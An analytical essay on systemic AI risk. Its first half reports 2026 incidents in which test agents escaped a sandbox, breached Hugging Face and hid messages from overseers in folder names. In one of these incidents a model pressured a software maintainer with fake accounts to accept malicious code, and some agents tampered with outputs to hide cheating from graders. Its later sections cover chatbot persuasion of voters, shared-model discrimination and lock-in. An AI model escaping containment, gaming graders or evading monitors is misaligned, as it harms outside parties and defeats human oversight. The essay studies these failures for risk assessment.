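In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to turn a security flaw into a working attack. The agents ran in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect their full abilities. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of what followed to an internal research model that the company never meant to release and had trained to persist and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, also took part.

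On July 8, agents got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the service that supplied the sandbox with software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, might host the answers to their test. Between July 11 and 13, they broke in by combining login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online with flaws in the platform's systems. They ran code on 41 of the programs that process the platform's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers. They went from a single program to control across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

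The agents were working on separate tasks and had no official way to talk to each other, so they left notes in Artifactory. When OpenAI blocked this, agents began writing messages in folder names instead, and used them to pass on stolen credentials and tools.

OpenAI's figures suggest that the agents cheated mostly when honest work had failed. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Training had also rewarded similar shortcuts. In one earlier exercise, an agent that was supposed to rebuild a program copied the hidden original and received full credit.

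The tendency also depended heavily on the setting. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that its commercial products use, attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold, even though the model's skills were the same. This is reassuring about customers' use of the products, but a developer who measures a model's tendency in one setting learns rather little about it in another.

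OpenAI lost control of its agents for a while. An internal team saw agents use the message board in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the test. On July 5, after the agents overloaded Artifactory, responders found that it was thoroughly compromised and took it offline. The tests resumed on July 7, and a day later agents were on the internet again. OpenAI did not connect its own models with the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it. Shutdown then worked, but the company did not find and stop one last version of the research model until July 29.

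This incident was a control failure that caused no systemic harm. It mainly affected one company's servers, OpenAI reports no impact on its own customers' data, and people stopped it. It could have caused systemic harm because many developers build on what they download from Hugging Face, and a tampered file there could spread to otherwise unconnected products. The agents modified one private code repository and proposed merging the change, but it never reached production.

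Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, called this the first documented case of an AI agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's production systems. In January, a Claude model had already broken into a real company's systems during a test, but without escaping. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes that case and three others like it. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left it connected.

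The same outside partner had built all four of Anthropic's faulty tests, which is a small example of shared dependence. The search also shows how hard such events are to find. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. Anthropic found the fourth only in August, in transcripts that the scan had missed, and then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as serious. Four in 481 million can't be read as an error rate, because in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to do anything similar.

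### The UK test and its replay

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, also had an incident that month. It had asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately given them internet access and disabled some safety filters. On July 28, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems and contained the problem within about an hour. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent had taken unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs.

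Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that nine of those ten runs used Claude Mythos 5. That is 21% of the 43 runs with that model, compared with one of 79 runs, or just over 1%, for all the other models together. The numbers are small, but they suggest that models with the same opportunity to misbehave can differ greatly in how often they try to, or in how often they are able to. The count alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

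In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people will install. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed. The result was therefore even less systemic than the Hugging Face intrusion, but the method was more systemic because, if the maintainer had given in, the code would have reached everyone who installed the next version. The size of the harm would have depended on the project's popularity and very little on the agent's goal.

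In its written reasoning during the hacking test, Mythos 5 often described its targets as simulated. To examine whether this explained its behaviour, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation, ran it again, and asked the model directly about the scope of its task. The model again often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, it said that an attack would harm real people.

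This weakens the excuse, because the model could identify the harm when asked and often attacked anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should take bad behavior seriously as evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. But any replay is still a simulation, and a model that notices this may act differently from how it would outside one.

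Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Better training may have weakened the tendency to attack, or the newer models may be better at recognizing tests, in which case the test no longer measures that tendency as intended.

### Why METR judged the risk low

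Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, up from very low in February. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that judgment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or black out any passage but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions.

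Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they had a lower opinion of its monitoring than they would have had from the public evidence alone.

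Of the three parts of Anthropic's argument, METR relied mostly on capability, the part that AI companies are working hardest to change. A limit on ability lasts only until someone trains a model that exceeds it, while good safeguards can keep working for the next model. Two weeks later, METR published a second review, this time with much more access to Anthropic's data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risks from models that automate AI research, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

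Neither review applies the criteria for systemic risk, and METR did not set out to. A low risk can still be systemic, because the criteria concern the kind of harm, not its probability. The kind of catastrophe METR considered would easily meet the criteria of scale and collective harm.

### Are the incidents evidence about catastrophe?

In September, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the wave of incidents and the pace of progress had led a number of researchers and company leaders to think it urgent to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing one form of training to improve safety.

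The case for treating the incidents as evidence is partly that they resemble early steps of a takeover that used to look speculative. Critics could reasonably ask why a model would ever break out of its environment, secretly coordinate with other models or deceive the people running it. By the end of July 2026, models had been documented doing the first two, and something close to the third, without anyone having trained them to be malicious. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tampered with their outputs to hide cheating from the automated graders, though it found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Serious unauthorized communication between agents also rose sharply over one of the training runs behind the main model.

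OpenAI described the Hugging Face intrusion as misaligned behavior in an "outlier scenario". It took a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents, in a setting without the company's usual safeguards. The agents were trying to get test answers and had no other apparent use for Hugging Face. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His remark helps rule out misuse but has little bearing on loss of control, which requires no bad intent from anyone.

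Sienicki and Sienicki raise a more general objection. On one typical path to extinction, an AI-related hazard has real effects, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, the damage reaches all of civilization, and civilization fails to recover. Each step needs its own evidence, and evidence for one "does not automatically support the entire pathway". The July intrusion had real effects, but people intervened and ended it.

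Both sides can be partly right. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a skeptic gave each of four steps a one-in-ten chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened: models break out of their restraints without being asked to, they attack real outsiders, people fail to stop them, and the damage is permanent. The chance of all four is 1 in 10,000. If the incidents make the first two steps certain, it rises to 1 in 100. The skeptic can truthfully object that we have learned nothing about permanent damage, but should still raise the estimate of the overall risk a hundredfold.

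People disagree about whether the incidents settle those first steps. Some will say they do, because they see an agent hunting for test answers as doing much the same thing as one trying to gain lasting power, while others will say the incidents barely change the risk, because seeking power would need a quite different kind of motive, which no incident has revealed. On present evidence, the early steps look much more likely than they did, at least for models under pressure to finish a hard task with few safeguards. People stopped them every time, but at OpenAI only after several missed warnings.

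Cotra complains that nobody can settle the matter with the available methods. The science of loss of control is "nascent", companies do not make standardized claims that outsiders could prove false, and it is hard to tell whether a model that scores well on an alignment test is well behaved or has merely learned to pass the test.

On July 23, two members of the US Congress, one from each party, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that names the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft is dated July 13, before anyone outside Hugging Face knew of the break-in, so the incident helped to promote the bill but did not inspire it. The bill would require companies to report serious events only if they happen outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents were in a structured test, so this requirement might not have covered the intrusion.

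### Two meanings of security

The security category in the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues combines two meanings of the word. One is protecting computers and data from attack, which engineers do with software updates and better passwords. The other is keeping states from going to war or coming close to it, which diplomats pursue through treaties, hotlines and deterrence. The two can conflict. For example, a government that discovers a flaw in common software and keeps it secret can spy on its rivals, but leaves its own hospitals exposed.

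A loss of control can also become a security problem between states. For five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, the public did not know whose agent was responsible. In that case the victim was a company, and the party responsible came forward. If a runaway agent had instead entered a foreign defense ministry's networks during a crisis, five days would have been a long time for the ministry not to know who had attacked it.

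Uuk and colleagues list warfare separately, as a category concerning weapons of mass destruction. The harm could come from misuse, such as a terrorist group using a model to help make a biological or chemical weapon, or from a malfunction, such as command software mistaking a weather balloon for a missile. An arms race in such software would be a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because it leaves each side less time to think before responding. Large attacks with these weapons would count as systemic under almost any reading of the criteria, but it is uncertain how much AI adds to their probability. Anthropic's report treats chemical and biological weapons as a threat separate from misalignment, with its own thresholds.

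The evidence about ordinary cyberattacks is better. In August more than a hundred companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organizations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They expected hospitals and water treatment plants to be among the targets. The warning was a forecast, and some signatories sell the models and cloud services that defenders would buy.

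On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found nothing new in the attacks themselves, except that they were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

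These attacks are misuse, since a person chose each target, and no single attack is systemic. Together they come closer to systemic risk in the large-scale sense, because the same fall in cost makes all of them more likely at once. A region whose hospitals are all attacked in the same week has the same problem as the ten hospitals. The agency's finding about good practice is evidence against calling the situation systemic today, because if each organization can largely protect itself, individual remedies are still enough. That could change, as OpenAI expects attackers to copy what its agents did by accident and to deliberately use groups of cooperating agents. It advises companies to plan for this now.

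### A weakness that everyone shares

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government before making the disclosure. They are keeping their methods secret and did not name any of the affected algorithms.

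The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so they affect every product that uses the algorithm, however carefully each company wrote its own version. A company can correct a programming mistake in its own product without its competitors doing anything, but fixing these weaknesses requires replacing the algorithm everywhere. The US government wants organizations to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards designed to withstand quantum computers. It relies on different mathematics and does not share these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own move in several years but now aim for the first half of 2027.

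No one is known to have been harmed, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they have an interest in saying so and outsiders cannot check the findings. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and also saw no immediate threat.

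It is nevertheless the most clearly systemic of these cases. Banks, hospitals and ministries that have no contact with each other can depend on the same algorithm, much as the ten hospitals depended on one model. Some of the harm would also be irreversible, because an eavesdropper who recorded encrypted messages years ago could read them once the method became known, and no later improvement could make those copies secret again. The exposure existed before the discovery, since the weaknesses have always been there. Systemic exposure of this kind requires only a shared part that could fail for everyone at once, even if there is no attacker. Eight large companies, many of them competitors, publicly backed the faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), and few other flaws seem likely to concern Apple, Oracle and Cloudflare equally.

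AI's role in this is ambiguous. Models found an existing weakness that nobody was known to have found before. At least two companies and a government now know about it, and harm becomes more likely as more people know. The companies reply that early discovery gives defenders time, and that other laboratories would have found the weakness anyway. The second claim is plausible, since two laboratories found it independently within months. Their remark that "American labs are not the only research labs" also concerns security in the diplomat's sense, since a state that found such a weakness alone could quietly read other states' secrets.

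Replacing the algorithm will not end the shared dependence. If everyone adopts the same new standards, everyone will again rely on the same mathematics, and the protection will last as long as no person or machine finds a flaw in that mathematics.

### Why these risks are called operational

Uuk and colleagues label control and security "operational". The label makes sense from the point of view of the people who run AI models, because containment, monitoring and incident response are their daily work. Much of the Hugging Face story consists of operational decisions about whether an alert justified stopping a test, whether it was safe to start again, and who needed to hear about the message board.

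But readers can easily mistake the label for a measure of severity. A minister who sees "operational" at one end of a list and "existential" at the other might well leave the operational risks to technicians, without realizing that loss of control is also the standard route to human extinction in the literature on AI risk.

It also suggests that some operator can fix the problem. OpenAI could rebuild its sandbox, and UK AISI could stop giving its test agents internet access. But nobody operates the world's cryptography in that sense, and an arms race has at least two operators, each of whom may be running its own systems well.

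## Harm to democracy and fundamental rights

Harm to democracy can arise from many events that each look minor or even normal, such as a chatbot answering a question or a bank refusing a loan. Often there is no escaped agent, server outage or other distinct incident for a team to investigate. It is hard to tell when the events together amount to more than a large number of small wrongs.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

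Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and classifies harms by whose interest is set back. Suppose police use a facial recognition system that works badly on dark skin. A man stopped because of a false match suffers individual harm. What Smuha calls collective harm is the sum of the individual harms to all the people of color the system misjudges. The system also causes societal harm, because it damages the interest that everyone in the country, including people no camera scanned, has in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

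What Smuha calls "societal harm" is roughly what Hacker and colleagues call "collective harm." "Societal" is the safer word wherever Smuha's distinction matters.

Her distinction suggests a rough test. Rights violations are more than many separate wrongs if they also harm people whose own rights were not violated. Biased verdicts meet this test, since people who never enter a courtroom still depend on fair courts. Overcharging a thousand shop customers by $3 each probably does not.

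Courts mainly hear individual complaints, so society at large has few ways to act on a shared interest, and even direct victims may have given up their claim. Smuha describes an "egocentrism problem", in which people agree to a practice because it benefits them, though others bear some of the harm. For example, a company can use one consenting person's data to target someone who never consented. A skeptic could argue that societal harm is just individual harm to the whole population, which may be right philosophically, but these practical problems would remain.

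### An election decided by 10,001 voters

Candidate A wins an election by 510,000 votes to 490,000. If 10,001 of A's voters had switched to candidate B, B would have won by 500,001 to 499,999. That is about one in 100 voters, or one in 51 of A's supporters.

Suppose a popular chatbot caused the switch by mentioning B's strengths slightly more often than A's. Each voter heard nothing false and voted freely. None of the 10,001 has lost much, and perhaps no court would find that anyone had breached their rights, but the whole country has a different government. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* credits Brakel (2021) with the argument that subtle manipulation could change an election without violating individual rights.

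The harm is also out of proportion to the number of nudges. If the chatbot had switched 9,999 voters, A would still have won by two votes and would govern. Switching one more would have produced a tie, and switching another would have made A lose. Nobody could say which of the 10,001 voters was the decisive one, and each voter's complaint would look trivial to a lawyer who examined it alone.

Changes in turnout can also reverse the result. Each switch closes the gap by two votes, while a supporter of A who stays home, or an extra supporter of B who turns out, closes it by one. Reversing the result through turnout alone therefore takes 20,001 people.

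### What persuasion experiments have found

Whether a chatbot could do this depends on how much it can persuade people. Lin and colleagues had Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (summarized in Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues in Britain, in conversations of about nine minutes (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured actions as well as opinions by having chatbots urge people to sign a real petition with their name and email address (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla compared one openly persuasive conversation with eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot that people used for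 everyday tasks (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026).

| Experiment | Participants | Average effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, in Vargiu and Nai | More than 2,300 in the US | 2–3 points on a 100-point scale of candidate preference | About a third after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 707 issues | 76,977 in the UK | 9.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement | 36–42% after a month, for one model |
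| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | 14,779 in the UK | 12.8 percentage points more signatures in one study, 19.7 in the other | A signature is a single act |
| Velez and colleagues, open | 1,406 in the US | 0.36 standard deviations | Measured only right afterwards |
| Velez and colleagues, covert | 2,566 in the US | 0.034 standard deviations | Measured at the end of the eight weeks |

A standard deviation measures how spread out opinions are. On the five-point scale that Velez and colleagues used, the open conversation shifted people's opinions by about half a point and the covert persuasion by a twentieth of a point.

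Voters seem harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. When Lin and colleagues ran a similar test on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits. David Rand, one of Lin's co-authors, told Scientific American that the presidential result was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign ads. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

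Much of the public worry has been about microtargeting, or tailoring messages to individuals. The evidence that this makes them more persuasive is weak. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the 707-issue experiment, personal data added less than half a point on average. However, conversation in that experiment was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text from the same model, which conflicts with Argyle and colleagues' finding on interaction.

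Giving people more information was the most persuasive technique. Instructing a chatbot to use facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with every advantage they tested would have an effect of 16 points overall and 26 points among people who were initially opposed. In these conditions, it made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of under six claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across all conditions. A voter would therefore hear six or seven false claims in one conversation instead of roughly one. The false claims appear to be a by-product, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

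In the petition experiments, however, the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and instructing chatbots to use facts was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Chatbots changed the opinions of people who disagreed, but got signatures mainly from people who already agreed. In the imaginary election, that makes turning out B's idle supporters more promising than converting A's, even though it takes twice as many people. But signing a petition takes less effort than voting, so the results may not carry over to turnout.

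### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In almost all of these experiments, the researchers paid people to have a political conversation. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service to study what happens when people mostly talk about something else. They recruited registered voters in three American states and gave them four weeks to get used to the service. For the next eight weeks, the researchers secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

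The chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. Five weeks into the experiment, when only a third of users had encountered the topic, the researchers tried to create more openings by adding an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggesting economic questions on the home page. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned.

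The rarity of the covert arguments only partly explains their small effect. Even among people who received them, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more of its arguments but were no more persuaded. The covert arguments were probably weak because they were made in passing, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

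Users were also slightly more likely than the control group to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade its users would presumably lose more of them.

This is the best evidence that experiments with captive audiences overstate the danger, but it covers only one way to make a chatbot sway its users. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and kept them mild. A company could instead train a model to persuade, or feed it slanted sources. The participants also knew that they were in a study. However, Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects in a polarized contest.

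Translated into votes, the covert effect was about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the intended one. In an electorate of a million, 1 point is 10,000 votes, enough to turn a 510,000 to 490,000 result into a tie. But this assumes that every voter uses the same chatbot. If a quarter of them do, 2,500 votes change and the leading candidate still wins by 15,000.

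The open conversation had an effect of 21 percentage points. In a referendum on basic income, about 48,000 such conversations would move 10,001 votes, or about 119,000 if only two-fifths of the effect lasted until polling day. Whoever ran them would have to get that many people to take part in a conversation about basic income.

### What happened in the 2026 midterms

Evidence from real elections is mostly about exposure. According to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI-generated political ads worth more than $137 million by October, compared with $50,000 worth in the 2024 cycle. The project called its tally "almost certainly" too low. One ad showed the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at a card that read "Death to America". CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns using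 AI to text voters and sometimes to persuade them. In *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, Bayar (2026) warns that such chatbots may give voters false information or make promises that the campaign doesn't endorse.

None of this shows that any votes changed. After the midterms, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still listed the technology's reliability and effectiveness among the fundamental open questions.

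Estimates of how often voters consult AI depend on whether one counts conversations or voters. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September concerned elections or voting. A survey reported by Xinhua found that one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. These figures can both be true, because someone who talks to a chatbot every day needs to ask about the ballot only once.

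### From a changed opinion to a damaged democracy

A voter who moves from 30 to 33 on a 100-point scale still votes for the same candidate. By itself, an average shift of 3 points could mean either that everyone moved a little, which would change hardly any votes, or that three people in a hundred moved from one end of the scale to the other, which might change the result of a close election.

Rival parties can also both use persuasive chatbots, in which case much of the effect may cancel out, as it does with advertising. But a provider that tilts its own chatbot creates a deliberate form of algorithmic monoculture, in which every user gets the same push and no opponent is in the conversation to reply. Velez and colleagues point out that any such tilt has to appear in the chatbot's answers, where outside auditors could find it.

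Persuasion does not in itself harm a democracy. If 10,001 people had changed their minds after hearing B speak in the town square, everyone would call it campaigning. The objection to the chatbot is that voters did not know anyone was campaigning, so they could not discount the message or look for the other side. An election can go the same way for good or bad reasons, so neither the size of the swing nor the result measures the damage.

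Fear of manipulation can also damage a democracy, even if nobody's opinion has changed. Suppose the chatbot was neutral and A won narrowly but fairly. B's supporters may still suspect that it swayed 10,001 voters, and nobody could easily prove otherwise. A democracy needs the losers to accept that they lost, and such suspicion can make them less willing to do so. This is a reason to publish reassuring findings as readily as alarming ones.

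Losers and winners also need shared ways to settle what is true, such as newspapers, official counts and courts. OpenAI reported in October that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, some of which published them. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the case and tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute. A false story in a real newspaper misleads readers, and once they learn it was false, they have reason to doubt the true stories printed beside it.

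In the Brennan Center's tests, popular chatbots consistently pushed back against conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even content they had made. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a video is real may therefore not get a sound answer.

Persuasive AI can also repair shared beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than that of the open conversation in their own study. Whoever writes the AI's instructions decides whether it repairs shared beliefs or undermines them. Campaign groups on both the American left and right have begun to track what chatbots say about candidates, and the left's tool recommends ways to change what they say.

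### One model and five lenders

The taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues lists discrimination and fundamental rights as separate categories, although freedom from discrimination is itself a fundamental right. Other rights at stake include privacy and a fair trial. In one of Smuha's examples, officials decide on benefits or tax fraud with the help of an AI system whose reasoning they cannot check. The officials formally make the decisions, but with a long enough backlog they stop properly reviewing the system's output. A wrong decision harms the person it concerns. If officials in general can no longer explain their decisions or answer for their legality, this also harms the rule of law.

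Like the hiring software that ten employers shared, a shared lending model can shut the same people out everywhere. If the model is also biased, the exclusion falls more heavily on one group. Suppose five lenders each assess the same 2,000 people, all of whom would repay a loan. Half belong to a minority, and each lender wrongly refuses 30% of the minority applicants but only 10% of the majority. The lenders use either five models whose mistakes are unrelated or one model that gives the same result for a person every time.

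| Out of 1,000 good applicants | Five unrelated models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Minority: refused by any given lender | 300 | 300 |
| Minority: refused by all five | About 2 | 300 |
| Majority: refused by any given lender | 100 | 100 |
| Majority: refused by all five | 0 | 100 |

When lenders use unrelated models, minority applicants unfairly have to apply more often, but nearly all of them eventually get a loan, whereas 300 never get one when the lenders share a model.

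Individual human loan officers were at least as biased as a shared model. But officers differ, so an applicant rejected by one could try another. When lenders all use the same model, the applicants it rejects lose that option, and they also fail to build the credit history that might have changed the next decision.

Bommasani and others, in a 2022 paper that Hacker and colleagues cite, call this pattern outcome homogenization. The measure compares the share of people whom every system fails with the share expected if the systems made mistakes independently. In the example, the expected share is about 2 in 1,000. If a survey of the five lenders found 60 in 1,000, all five would be failing the same people about 25 times as often as expected by chance, even though each lender had its own software.

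This is hard to do. Each lender sees only its own refusals, so the count requires records from all five. Shared refusals can also be correct, since five competent lenders will all turn down a person who can't repay. People refused by every lender never get the chance to show that they would have repaid.

Tests of bias in single models are easier to run, and their results are mixed. In the studies that Hacker and colleagues reviewed, further training reduced some explicit biases, but larger models were not reliably fairer. Implicit bias, which appears in a model's associations rather than in open statements, seemed to grow with size in Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT models. Whether a biased model leads to people being shut out everywhere depends on how many organizations use it and how much weight they give it, which tests of the model don't measure.

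### Harm from older and weaker models

One objection is that none of this requires advanced AI. Lenders used statistical scores long before chatbots existed. Hacker and colleagues themselves point out that image models well behind the frontier have produced fake nude pictures. In the 707-issue experiment, extra training for persuasion raised the effect of an open model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 to 9 points, which matched a version of GPT-4o from 2024.

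The facts are right, but an existing risk can still grow if more capable models make the harm more likely or worse. In the same experiment, persuasiveness rose by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model. Better models are also used in more products, and people trust them more.

More accurate models can still lead people to act on more false statements. Chelli and others (2024) tested chatbots on medical literature reviews and found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Later models have generally continued to improve. But a fluent answer with plausible sources is harder to doubt. If a new model makes errors half as often, but people act on its answers without checking five times as often, they will act on two and a half times as many errors.

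This reply is less convincing for discrimination, because the number of lenders that use a model can matter more than how capable it is. The objection therefore doesn't show that these risks aren't systemic, but it does show that, unlike sudden loss of control, they aren't limited to the most advanced models.

### Grok and the "real cause"

Another objection is that AI is a tool, like a camera or a printing press, and was never the real cause of these harms. When Grok made sexualized images of real people, a user typed each request and X displayed the result. Similarly, a lender chose the biased software, and Iranian operatives wrote the instructions for the fake reporters.

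Each image wronged the person in it. The harm becomes societal if women who have not been depicted stop posting photographs, or stay out of public debate, because they expect the same treatment. Hacker and colleagues write of "industrializing sexual harassment", and the word fits because Grok made such pictures on request, on a platform that already had an audience. Previously, someone needed image-editing skills and time to fake one, and then had to find people to show it to.

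The harm from these images had more than one cause. It took a user's request, a model that would comply, and a network that would spread the result, and most of the harm would not have happened if any one of these had been missing. Smuha calls this the problem of many hands, and finds it among the components of an AI system, among the people inside an organization, and among the organizations that use the system. Each person or organization involved can truthfully say that their own part was small, but if that excused them, nobody would be answerable for the whole harm.

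It is more useful to ask who could have stopped the harm. In Grok's case, this favors acting on the model, because one change can block a request from every user, while police would have to pursue users one at a time. Changing the model does not work when people run an image model on their own computers. The remaining options are to act on the network that carries the pictures or against the person who made them.

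The objection is stronger when the provider itself is the manipulator. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues cite the episode to illustrate the fear that companies could steer what millions of users believe. In their own experiment, changing an ordinary model's instructions made it campaign covertly. The same model did not do this without those instructions, so the danger came from whoever controlled it, and a test of what the model can do would hardly reveal it.

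Hacker and colleagues accept much of this, which is why their framework has separate levels for models inside platforms and inside institutions. A laboratory test of Grok could have shown that it would edit a photograph to undress the person in it, but not how many people would ask it to or how many others would see the result.

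## Irreversible societal change and existential risk

Uuk and colleagues define irreversible change as lasting harm to society that is very hard or impossible to undo. Voters who regret an election can choose differently at the next one, but if the winner abolishes elections, a mistake that should have lasted four years may last for generations. Duration alone doesn't make a harm irreversible. A motorway through a city center may stand for sixty years only because nobody wants to pay to remove it. Irreversible harm can also happen quickly, as when a fire destroys an archive in an hour and no one can restore it.

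### Lock-in and existential risk

An arrangement is locked in when it blocks its own correction. Schön and colleagues treat lock-in as a strict form of path dependence. Path dependence means that past decisions make some later choices harder than others, and under lock-in the alternatives are effectively out of reach. Railway gauges are a familiar case of path dependence. American railways used more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, attributes the eventual standard largely to the Union's victory. No railway today changes its gauge first, because changing alone would cut it off from its neighbors.

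A definition of lock-in that requires escape to be impossible misses an important case. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, describes a group in power that could change its views and alter society but never does. Forethought prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run outcome goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. This definition covers entrenched rulers, but it also covers much that is harmless, and Forethought concedes that it draws no sharp line between lock-in and other path dependence. Blocked correction is a more useful idea for judging harms because it focuses on the courts, elections, newspapers and spare skills that a society uses to repair its mistakes.

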